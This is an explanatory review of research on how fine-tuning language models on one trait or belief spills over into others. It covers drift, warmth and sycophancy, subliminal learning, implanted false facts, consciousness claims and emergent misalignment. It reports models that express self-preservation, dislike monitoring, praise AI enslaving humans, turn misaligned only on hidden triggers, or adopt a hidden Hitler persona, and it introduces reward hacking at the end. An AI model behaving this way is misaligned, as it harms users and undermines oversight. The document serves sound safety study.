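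A harmful side effect can still be coherent. Someone who believes a machine can feel might well expect it to want to keep running, so the link between sentience and self-preservation is easy to understand. The rise in spitefulness after training on virtue ethics has no such explanation. But before we treat any of these effects as a link between two traits, we need to know whether training on something else would have had the same effect.

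### What changes whatever the target?

Hunter and colleagues estimate drift in two ways, from neutral training and from runs with other targets. The table shows both estimates for the traits they single out in Qwen3.5-9B. The neutral figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trait | After neutral training | Average over other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
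| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

Across all traits and models, the two estimates correlated at 0.46. In Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did. It is unclear why the average over other targets is larger, but examples that display a strong trait may move the model further from its usual way of answering than neutral examples do.

These averages can also be used to predict spillover. For example, you can predict how training on cooperation will affect claims of sentience by averaging the change in those claims over the runs with other targets. Such predictions correlated with actual spillover at 0.58, compared with 0.32 for predictions based on human psychology, even though they use no information about how the two traits are related.

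Hunter and colleagues compared the drift in Qwen3.5-9B with the differences between the assistant and its base model, trait by trait, and found a correlation of 0.88. This figure is inflated because both quantities are measured from the same starting scores, and a trait near the top of the scale has little room to move except down. After the researchers adjusted for starting levels, the correlation was still 0.72. One interpretation is that almost any further training undoes some of the training that made the model a polite and careful assistant.

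Suppose fine-tuning on narcissism raised Qwen3.5-9B's claims of sentience by 0.80. Drift would account for 0.72 of that rise, so it would be weak evidence that these two forms of self-importance are linked. Drift can also make related traits appear to move in opposite directions. Cooperation training lowered caring about the user by 0.52 on average across the three models, but the average run on Qwen3.5-9B lowered it by 0.99, so cooperation may have reduced caring less than other targets did. Similarly, the rise of 0.84 in compliance with harmful requests shrinks to about 0.28 after subtracting drift, if all three models drift as Qwen3.5-9B does, which they may not.

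The forecast from human psychology has the same problem, because the researchers compared it with raw spillover. Subtracting drift first might raise its score by removing movement unrelated to the target, or lower it if some of the apparent successes were drift. Until someone does this, 0.32 is not a reliable measure of how human-like the links between a model's traits are.

Drift also appeared in the models' internal activity. In an earlier version of the study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait, and recorded how their activations changed on 50 neutral prompts. All the changes shared a component in the same direction, which made up about half the length of each one. Even after the researchers removed this component, the changes for traits that were opposites in behaviour pointed in no more opposite directions than those for random pairs.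 The difference-based steering vectors described earlier came closer to the expected layout, perhaps because they came from answers that expressed the value, while the neutral prompts did not ask for such answers.

### Effects that run one way

Fine-tuning a model on one trait often shifted a second trait much more than fine-tuning on the second shifted the first. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted from human psychology, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training on power-seeking, narcissism or acquiring resources raised or lowered spitefulness by at most 0.17.

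Hunter and colleagues tested whether traits affect each other symmetrically by using the effect of training trait B on trait A to predict the effect of training A on B. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning, but 0.56 for reinforcement learning. So a developer who wanted to know which harmless traits might make a model spiteful if trained could not find out by using supervised fine-tuning to make it spiteful and seeing what else changed.

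Some of this asymmetry may be unrelated to the traits, because the runs moved their targets by different amounts. If spillover were always 20% of the change in the target, a run that moved A by 3 would move B by 0.6, while a run that moved B by 1 would move A by 0.2. Drift also adds to the asymmetry. If claims of sentience rise after almost any training, they will rise after training on risk-taking, whether or not claiming sentience makes a model take more risks.

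### Does the training data carry other traits?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers for fine-tuning, so a model trained on them may pick up some of Claude's general character along with the target trait, whatever that trait is. In an earlier version of the study, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on answers by three other models that they had not asked to display any trait, then checked whether Llama had moved toward each writer's own traits. The correlation was 0.90 for answers by Qwen3-8B, 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. Drift may therefore come from imitating the writer as well as from returning to the base model. Reinforcement learning uses no example answers, which may be one reason its side effects differ.

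Filtering the examples may not remove every trace of a trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write nothing but sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to favour owls. The researchers call this subliminal learning. They found that broad misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

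The student may pick up related traits too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) covers preferences for 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities. Training on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In all 30 combinations of model, topic and training data, preferences in the same group as the teacher's, such as similar colours, gained more on average than those in other groups. At least one rival preference gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases, compared with the roughly 97% expected if nothing were transmitted and all 30 candidates were equally likely to gain the most.

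This looks like coherent spillover, since similar preferences rise together even though the training data mentions none of them. But subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the side effects of training on Claude's example answers. Cloud and colleagues found it only when teacher and student shared a base model or had base models that behaved alike, and Claude is not known to share a base model with Qwen or Nemotron. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, so teacher and student are the same model, but whether hidden signals matter there is an open question.

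The effect may also depend on LoRA, a common training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. The add-on's size is set by its "rank". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of replies when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

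"Artifact" may be too strong a word, because Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not say how that service trains its models. Still, Hunter and colleagues also used LoRA, at rank 32, for both kinds of training. The side effects they found might have been different if they had trained all of the model's weights or used a different system prompt.

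### Training for warmth

Warmth is a useful test because people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied whether models do the same in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

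The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual accuracy. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions and averaged 7.4. In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models and conditions. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not fall, which suggests that the models had not simply become less capable.

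As a control for drift, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning on these conversations damaged accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Telling models to be warm in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

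In an October reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset at almost ten times the size and added a control that kept the original replies and their tone. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Test | Llama: original tone | Llama: warm | Qwen: original tone | Qwen: warm | DeepSeek: original tone | DeepSeek: warm |
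|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Training on replies in their original tone often lowered test scores as much as training on warm replies, or more. On this evidence, much of the loss that seemed to come from warmth was drift. Shi and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the long, casual conversations used in training are unlike the short factual questions in the tests.

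Both studies may be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion weights, whereas the smallest model in the cold control had 32 billion. In the *Nature* study, the only model that lost general knowledge after warmth training was also the smallest, so small models may be easier to damage with any training. The newer study also can't settle whether warmth increases sycophancy, because its original models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of cases, which left little room for them to get worse.

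Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives warmth a larger role than their title suggests. They wrote two sets of answers to the same 4,803 prompts. The first was warm throughout, and the second used a tone suited to the subject, such as firm when a user was wrong. Models trained on the warm set were honest under pressure in 27%, 22% and 55% of cases, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% after training on the second set. All three differences are in the direction we would expect from a human-like trade-off between kindness and candour. But the second set also taught the models to stand firm, so the differences may have arisen because it raised honesty, not because the warm set lowered it.

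The results on safety also conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training made models easier to talk into producing harmful content. They reduced the problem by rewriting the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable, while keeping the assistant warm and calming. So equally warm models may differ in safety, depending on how the users in their training conversations behave.

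## Does a belief instilled in a model spread to connected beliefs?

Training a model on one belief usually changes others. In the most careful experiment, the change spread to the beliefs selected beforehand using a theory of human psychology. But models trained on very different beliefs often change in similar ways, which suggests that much of the change has little to do with links between beliefs.

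### Beck's cognitive model

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, traces many of people's reactions to a few core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable. Suppose a man who believes he is incapable misses a deadline. His automatic thought, the one that comes to mind at once, might be that he always makes a mess of things. The same belief would shape his rules for living (never take on anything hard), how he copes (he asks a colleague to finish the job), what he notices and remembers (earlier failures) and how he explains the event (his lack of ability, rather than an unrealistic deadline).

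Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this theory to predict where a change in a language model would spread. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, they trained models only on automatic thoughts, then tested the other levels.

Wu and colleagues trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, separately on each of six sets of short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote each set from a different core belief: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. Each set had about 343 reactions, and at most 1.2% of them contained a word naming the belief.

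For the test, clinicians wrote 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The model's choice is the reply to which it assigns the highest probability after an adjustment for length, so it doesn't generate any text. The situations cover eight levels of Beck's model. Wu and colleagues left out the trained level and two others that the training data touched on (emotions and responses to contrary evidence). The remaining five were core beliefs, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

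The paper sets out three rival predictions. If a model has learned only the wording of the reactions, its choices at the other levels should change in no particular direction. If it has picked up a general tone, training on "incapable" should raise all three negative beliefs by similar amounts. If it has learned the belief itself, "incapable" should rise more than anything else.

### How far the belief spread

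Before training, each belief received 16.7% of the choices on average, since there were six replies to choose from. Training on a belief raised its share at the untrained levels by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 31% and 41%. The share rose at all five levels in all ten models. The rise at the untrained levels was between 0.7 and 1.4 times the rise at the trained level.

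General tone, gloomy or cheerful, accounts for a little over a third of this spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, 77% of choices after training had the same tone as the trained belief, up from 50%. If the three beliefs with that tone had shared those choices equally, each would have risen from 16.7% to about 25.6%, or 9 percentage points, but the trained belief rose by 23. The same calculation attributes 7 of 19 points to tone for Qwen3-8B and 7 of 18 for Gemma-4-E4B.

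The one exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" by only 9.5. Nine clinicians who sorted the replies without seeing the answers also confused these two beliefs more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

When a model was trained on one belief, the directly opposite belief held up better than the other two beliefs that shared its tone. We would expect the reverse, with training on "incapable" counting against "capable" more than against "worthy" or "lovable". Wu and colleagues take the result as support for Beck's model, because the changes followed his three domains of worth, connection and competence. But it might also mean that training on "incapable" made competence a more likely topic, whichever side the reply took.

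### Simpler explanations

To check for drift, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. This neutral training alone caused a large drift, raising choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. But in every run, training on each belief raised it more than neutral training did, by 5 to 17 points for "worthy".

The belief spreads even when the matching reply has little resemblance to the training text, though resemblance strengthens the effect, and the models might also have been recognising familiar text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was 39 points for the third of test questions whose matching reply most resembled the training text, and 15 points for the third whose reply resembled it least. The belief also spread when Wu and colleagues trained only on the half of the sentences from which it was harder to guess (17.4 points, against 21.7 for the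 easier half).

More seriously, the trained models favoured replies that fit their belief almost regardless of the situation. Wu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each reply when the prompt was only "Say something." After they subtracted this, the rise shrank to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Models trained on "incapable" were also no more likely to choose incapable replies in situations about achievement than in situations about relationships. In Beck's theory, a core belief is a way of interpreting events, but these models seem mostly to have acquired a general preference for the sort of thing a person with the belief would say.

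Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had two of the trained models rate statements from standard questionnaires on self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy. The scores changed with the tone of the instilled belief but did not distinguish between the three domains.

### The same sentences as someone else's thoughts

If a model only learns to reproduce its training sentences, it should not matter whose thoughts they are supposed to be. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways, and the table shows the rise at untrained levels for each, in percentage points.

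| Sentences presented as | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| The thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam reduced the spread by roughly a fifth to a quarter. The spread seems to depend on whether the model produces the reaction as its own reply in a conversation. Differences in how well the models learned the sentences don't explain the reduction, since Qwen learned the worksheet version best and that version spread least. The word "I" doesn't explain it either, because the thought record also uses the first person and spread less than Sam's thoughts.

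The models predicted that other people would react according to the trained belief about as much as the models themselves did, whichever version they had been trained on. They predicted this even for Jordan, whose name never appeared in the training data. A person who feels worthless doesn't necessarily assume that everyone else feels that way, so it is doubtful that the models acquired a belief about the *self*.

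### "I don't know"

The strongest evidence that training changed more than the models' wording comes from tasks unrelated to the training data. Wu and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to 817 factual multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They then compared models trained on "incapable" with models trained on "capable", using only questions that both answered correctly without that option.

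The incapable models gave "I don't know" an average probability of 9.8% to 20.3%, compared with 3.1% to 4.4% for the capable models. In the five pairs of models tested, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it. Without that option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right, so the difference was not due to a lack of knowledge. It was not due to memorisation either, because the phrase appeared in only four of the 343 incapable reactions. The phrase appeared in five of the "worthless" reactions, and training on those had a smaller effect.

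The comparison is between two trained models, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from a drop in the incapable model's confidence and how much from a rise in the capable model's.

Before running the tests, Wu and colleagues predicted which pair of beliefs would most affect each of about a dozen behaviours. Only one other prediction held as clearly in all five sets of models: models trained on "worthless" were less likely than those trained on "worthy" to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. The difference was 7 to 15 points. The belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behaviour. Several other measures, such as stated confidence and giving up on hard problems, changed according to whether the belief was positive or negative, whatever its content. On one measure, the effect was the opposite of what was predicted, as models with positive beliefs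 were more willing to accept a bad deal in a negotiation.

### Are the trained models more orderly than people?

Wu and colleagues also gave a 48-question Chinese version of their test to 515 adults. People who chose a belief at one level tended to choose the same belief at another, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.14 for different beliefs with the same tone and −0.14 for beliefs with the opposite tone. Beck's model predicts this order, but the correlations are weak.

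People who chose a negative belief such as "incapable" at one level were barely more likely to choose it again at another level than to choose "worthless" or "unlovable". The correlation between levels was only 0.01 higher for the same negative belief than for a different one, compared with a difference of 0.13 among positive beliefs. Beck's theory described the trained models better than it described these people in this respect, since the trained belief received 46% to 52% of the models' choices with its tone, compared with the 33% expected from an even split.

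The models' beliefs are probably this orderly largely because of their training data. GPT-4o wrote each set of reactions from a single belief, and few people learn from such consistent examples. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with ones from other negative beliefs, this reduced the effect's specificity more than neutral replacements did. The human sample also included only 55 people above the usual cut-off for depression, and distinct negative beliefs may be easier to find in patients. Noise also lowers the human correlations, since there were only six questions per level.

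The human figures measure static constraint, which is how closely people's beliefs are related at one point in time. Nobody changed one of these people's core beliefs to see what else would change. The trained models' beliefs look more orderly than the people's, but this comparison doesn't show whether a new belief would spread in a more orderly way in a model or in a person.

### Political opinions

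Earlier work found that training a model on one political topic also affects its answers on others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 left- or right-leaning answers about one of six topics, after removing questions that also concerned another topic. GPT-4 then classified the models' answers on all six topics as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

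The table shows Llama's average scores before training and how far they moved after training on right-leaning answers. Both are calculated from the shares of left and right answers that Chen and colleagues report. Positive changes are shifts to the right.

| Trained on | Guns and crime | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting score) | −0.06 | −0.66 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
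| Guns and crime | +0.92 | +0.93 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.81 | +0.01 |
| Economy | +0.54 | +1.54 | +0.87 | +0.22 | +1.22 | +0.27 |
| Gender | +0.23 | +1.25 | +1.12 | +0.24 | +1.16 | +0.09 |
| Immigration | −0.20 | +0.48 | +0.70 | +0.90 | +0.64 | −0.06 |
| Race | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.90 | +0.11 | +1.34 | +0.16 |
| Science | +0.46 | +1.15 | +0.79 | +0.14 | +0.99 | +0.34 |

Most opinions moved right, which is the coherent direction in American politics. The sizes of the shifts are harder to explain by links between topics. Opinions on the economy and race moved a long way after almost any training, while opinions on science hardly moved. Training on science moved the economy score more than three times as far as the science score, partly because many of the "right-leaning" science answers were fairly neutral. Training on guns did not change opinions on immigration, and training on immigration moved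 opinions on guns slightly to the left, although Americans who favour gun rights also tend to favour tighter borders. The size of a shift seems to depend more on the topic tested than on the topic trained, which would be the case if every version of the training produced much the same general shift to the right.

The test may have exaggerated that shift. Chen and colleagues' template for collecting answers told the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology", which could be right, left or neutral. A model just trained on 1,000 right-leaning answers might choose a right-leaning ideology when told to reflect one, even if its opinions on individual issues hadn't changed. But Chen and colleagues also found similar shifts on the Political Compass, a separate test of 62 human-written questions.

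*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a general shift of this kind inside four small models. It found internal units that changed regardless of the topic used for fine-tuning. Copying the activity of those units into a model that had not been fine-tuned moved its answers to the right on all topics. But keeping the units fixed during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average.

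### Sports teams, economics and music

Connections between beliefs can also be cultural. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name a favourite sports team. One copy was trained on 99 examples that named teams in the American South, and the other on 98 that named teams in coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

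The two fine-tuned models' political answers changed in much the same way. Terry asked each model to rate nine items, such as abortion and climate change, from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine, the original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, whereas the original model had answered 5.

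Since opposite training had similar effects, this looks like drift. Terry suggests that the models may just have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. They also wrote less coherently after training. When Terry asked them to explain their answers, they sometimes contradicted the number they had given or produced nonsense, and the coastal model did this more often. The wider spread of ratings may therefore be partly noise.

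Six months later, a study with richer training data produced a result closer to what Terry had expected. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with measured, academic answers. Right-leaning answers moved the model's views on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment to the right by an average of 0.19 on the study's scale, and left-leaning answers moved them to the left by 0.17. The shift extended to everyday subjects such as holiday plans and food, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Training on answers that expressed a fondness for country music also moved the model's politics to the right, and a fondness for indie and hip-hop moved them to the left.

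Terry's examples contained only team names, while the answers about music conveyed a whole personality, which gave the model more to generalise from. The two studies also used different models, and the effect seems to vary from model to model. In Google's Gemma 3, economics training moved views by only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left.

Some of Graham and colleagues' other results don't fit a coherent change of ideology. Training on balanced answers about economics also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so some of the apparent effect of the right-leaning answers was drift. The researchers also scored how extreme the model's answers were, from 0 to 1, on questions that probe hard-right and hard-left views. Training on right-leaning economics raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right questions, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones. A person who moved to the right would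 presumably warm to hard-right views and cool towards hard-left ones.

A belief may spread through word associations as well as related ideas. Models trained towards right-wing views preferred right to left at a fork in the road, clockwise to anticlockwise, and starboard to port, although no belief about taxation implies these preferences.

After Graham and colleagues trained a model on pseudoscientific advice about food safety, its answers changed on almost every topic tested. On a scale of credulity, they rose by 0.88 for health, 0.86 for history, and 0.59 for control questions that were supposed to be unrelated. The training also reduced the model's accuracy at school mathematics by 16 points, so its effects were not limited to beliefs.

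### Claiming to be conscious

Instilling a belief in a model can also change its preferences. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to claim that it is. The model then expressed preferences that were not in the training data. It said it disliked having its reasoning monitored, wanted lasting memory, was sad about being shut down, wished for more autonomy from its developer and believed that AI systems deserve moral consideration. It still cooperated on tasks. In the 24-trait study, training models to claim sentience also made them more inclined to preserve themselves.

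Most readers would associate these preferences with a claim to be conscious, and the model may have learned the same association from human writing about conscious machines. Graham and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they put five of the training examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning, the model expressed the new preferences in 27.4% of cases on average, nearly as often as the fine-tuned model (31.5%). Explicitly telling it to play a conscious AI raised the figure to 82.3%. The model therefore already had the association before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning activated it much less than role-play did.

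It is hard to say whether people would show the same pattern, because they already believe they are conscious. The closest human comparison is what people expect a conscious machine to want, but those expectations are about machines and may come from fiction.

### Implanted facts

Factual beliefs are easier to judge because researchers can work out what follows from a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

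They then tested whether the belief had spread by giving the model tasks that didn't mention the claim: writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The trained model usually answered as if the claim were true. Beliefs instilled with an older technique, which directly alters selected weights one sentence at a time, mostly didn't spread in this way.

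However, Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a detailed description that included supporting reasons and likely implications of the claim, so some of what looks like spread may be direct training. The model's beliefs were also inconsistent when a claim was wildly implausible. After learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, it used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

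### Changes during a conversation

A belief may also spread while a model is running, with no change to its weights. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to strengthen one symptom-like feature at a time, such as guilt or grandiosity, in models including Qwen3-32B. Features related to depression strengthened one another more than they strengthened features related to mania, and features related to mania likewise strengthened one another more than those related to depression. Many features stayed active after the steering stopped.

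We would expect this pattern if one gloomy belief leads to another. But the model repeatedly answered 30 questions about these symptoms, and each time it could see its previous answers to the other 29. Once steering had made those answers gloomy, the model could give more gloomy answers just by matching that text.

The same difficulty affects *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). In this study, Llama 3.1 8B played 3,309 characters based on real survey respondents. A second copy of the model identified a belief that mattered to each character, then tried to make the character more extreme about it over a 30-turn conversation. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would go to war for the belief.

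To test for spillover, Seckin and colleagues asked the same questions about a "consonant" belief, which fitted with the target belief, and about one the character considered unimportant. Answers about the consonant belief changed along with those about the target, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed comparatively low and stable. They conclude that the beliefs of AI agents form coherent structures.

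The comparison can't support that conclusion because some of the consonant beliefs nearly restate the target. Each consonant belief came from asking the character for one that was somewhat distinct from the target but followed naturally from it. One character's target was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its consonant belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. If enthusiasm for the first carries over to the second, it has barely spread to a different belief.

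The unimportant belief came from a list of ten, including that violets are more appealing than roses and that tea is more relaxing than coffee. Each character picked the one that resonated with it least. Such a belief would probably score low on willingness to go to war whatever the conversation's topic, so its stability is weak evidence of how beliefs are connected. A fairer comparison would be a second, unrelated belief that the character cares about as much as the first. For a character devoted to meaningful work, that might be a religious conviction.

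## How does training on a narrow fault make a model broadly misaligned?

Training a language model to make one kind of bad choice can lead it to give harmful answers on subjects the training never mentioned. Most of the bad behaviours researchers measure become more common together, though the size of the increase depends on the model, the training data and the wording of the question. One explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would behave this way and takes on that character's other traits. The effects of training on narrow good examples seem to spread much less.

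### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without being asked to or warning the user. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect too.

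The questions were open-ended, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

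Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues proposed that implied intent makes the difference, because giving a teacher the flawed examples he asked for is helpful, whereas slipping the same flaws into a customer's program looks malicious.

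Alternatively, the second control model may have learned to behave badly only when a request resembles the ones in its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by rewording the eight questions as requests for class materials. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of the reworded questions but almost none to the ordinary ones. Models trained on secure code gave almost none to either. For GPT-4o, the rate on the reworded questions was only 0.3%, so the educational request seems to have protected that model more fully.

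The control worked less well in a smaller model. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the educational version. Intent still had a faint effect at the start of training. Nadaf calculated that the first update on the ordinary version would shift the model's preference towards a misaligned answer over an aligned one by only about 7% more than the first update on the educational version. The evidence that intent matters is therefore good for GPT-4o but weak for this smaller model.

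### Misalignment that needs a trigger

A model can also learn to be misaligned only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, and it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

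They found that prompt format had a larger effect when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an instruction in the system prompt to format answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%, so a developer who tested only the standard questions without this instruction would have missed nearly all of the misalignment. With the instruction, the rate was still 22% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code.

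In another study, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to take on a hidden character, Hitler. The training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched his biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When Dubiński and colleagues tested such models with the same format, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the test questions. The individual training answers were mostly harmless, but together they identified Hitler, and the models already contained other information about him.

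### Which faults have this effect?

Training on many kinds of bad advice causes broad misalignment at least as effectively as training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. The wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, and the correct answers caused none. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

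A language model wrote those wrong answers, so the training text could have carried traces of a misaligned writer. To check this, Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This also caused broad misalignment, and the effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably already had a general way of behaving badly that the rewards could strengthen.

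The fault doesn't have to be harmful. Woodruff (2025) found emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on real human errors has had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on people's wrong mathematics answers and on insecure code from public projects, less than 1% of answers were misaligned once they excluded models that had become incoherent. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site and found broad misalignment. The lowest-rated answers caused more of it than the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated caused some, so part of the effect may be drift that doesn't depend on faults in the answers.

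Misalignment also depends on how much of the training data is bad and how thoroughly the model learns it. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as a model learned its harmful examples more thoroughly. They tried several training schedules on risky financial advice, but none clearly taught the advice equally well with less misalignment elsewhere.

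### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means earning a reward by gaming the test instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the checks but doesn't work. It is a more realistic source of misalignment than deliberately bad advice, because developers can reward it by accident.

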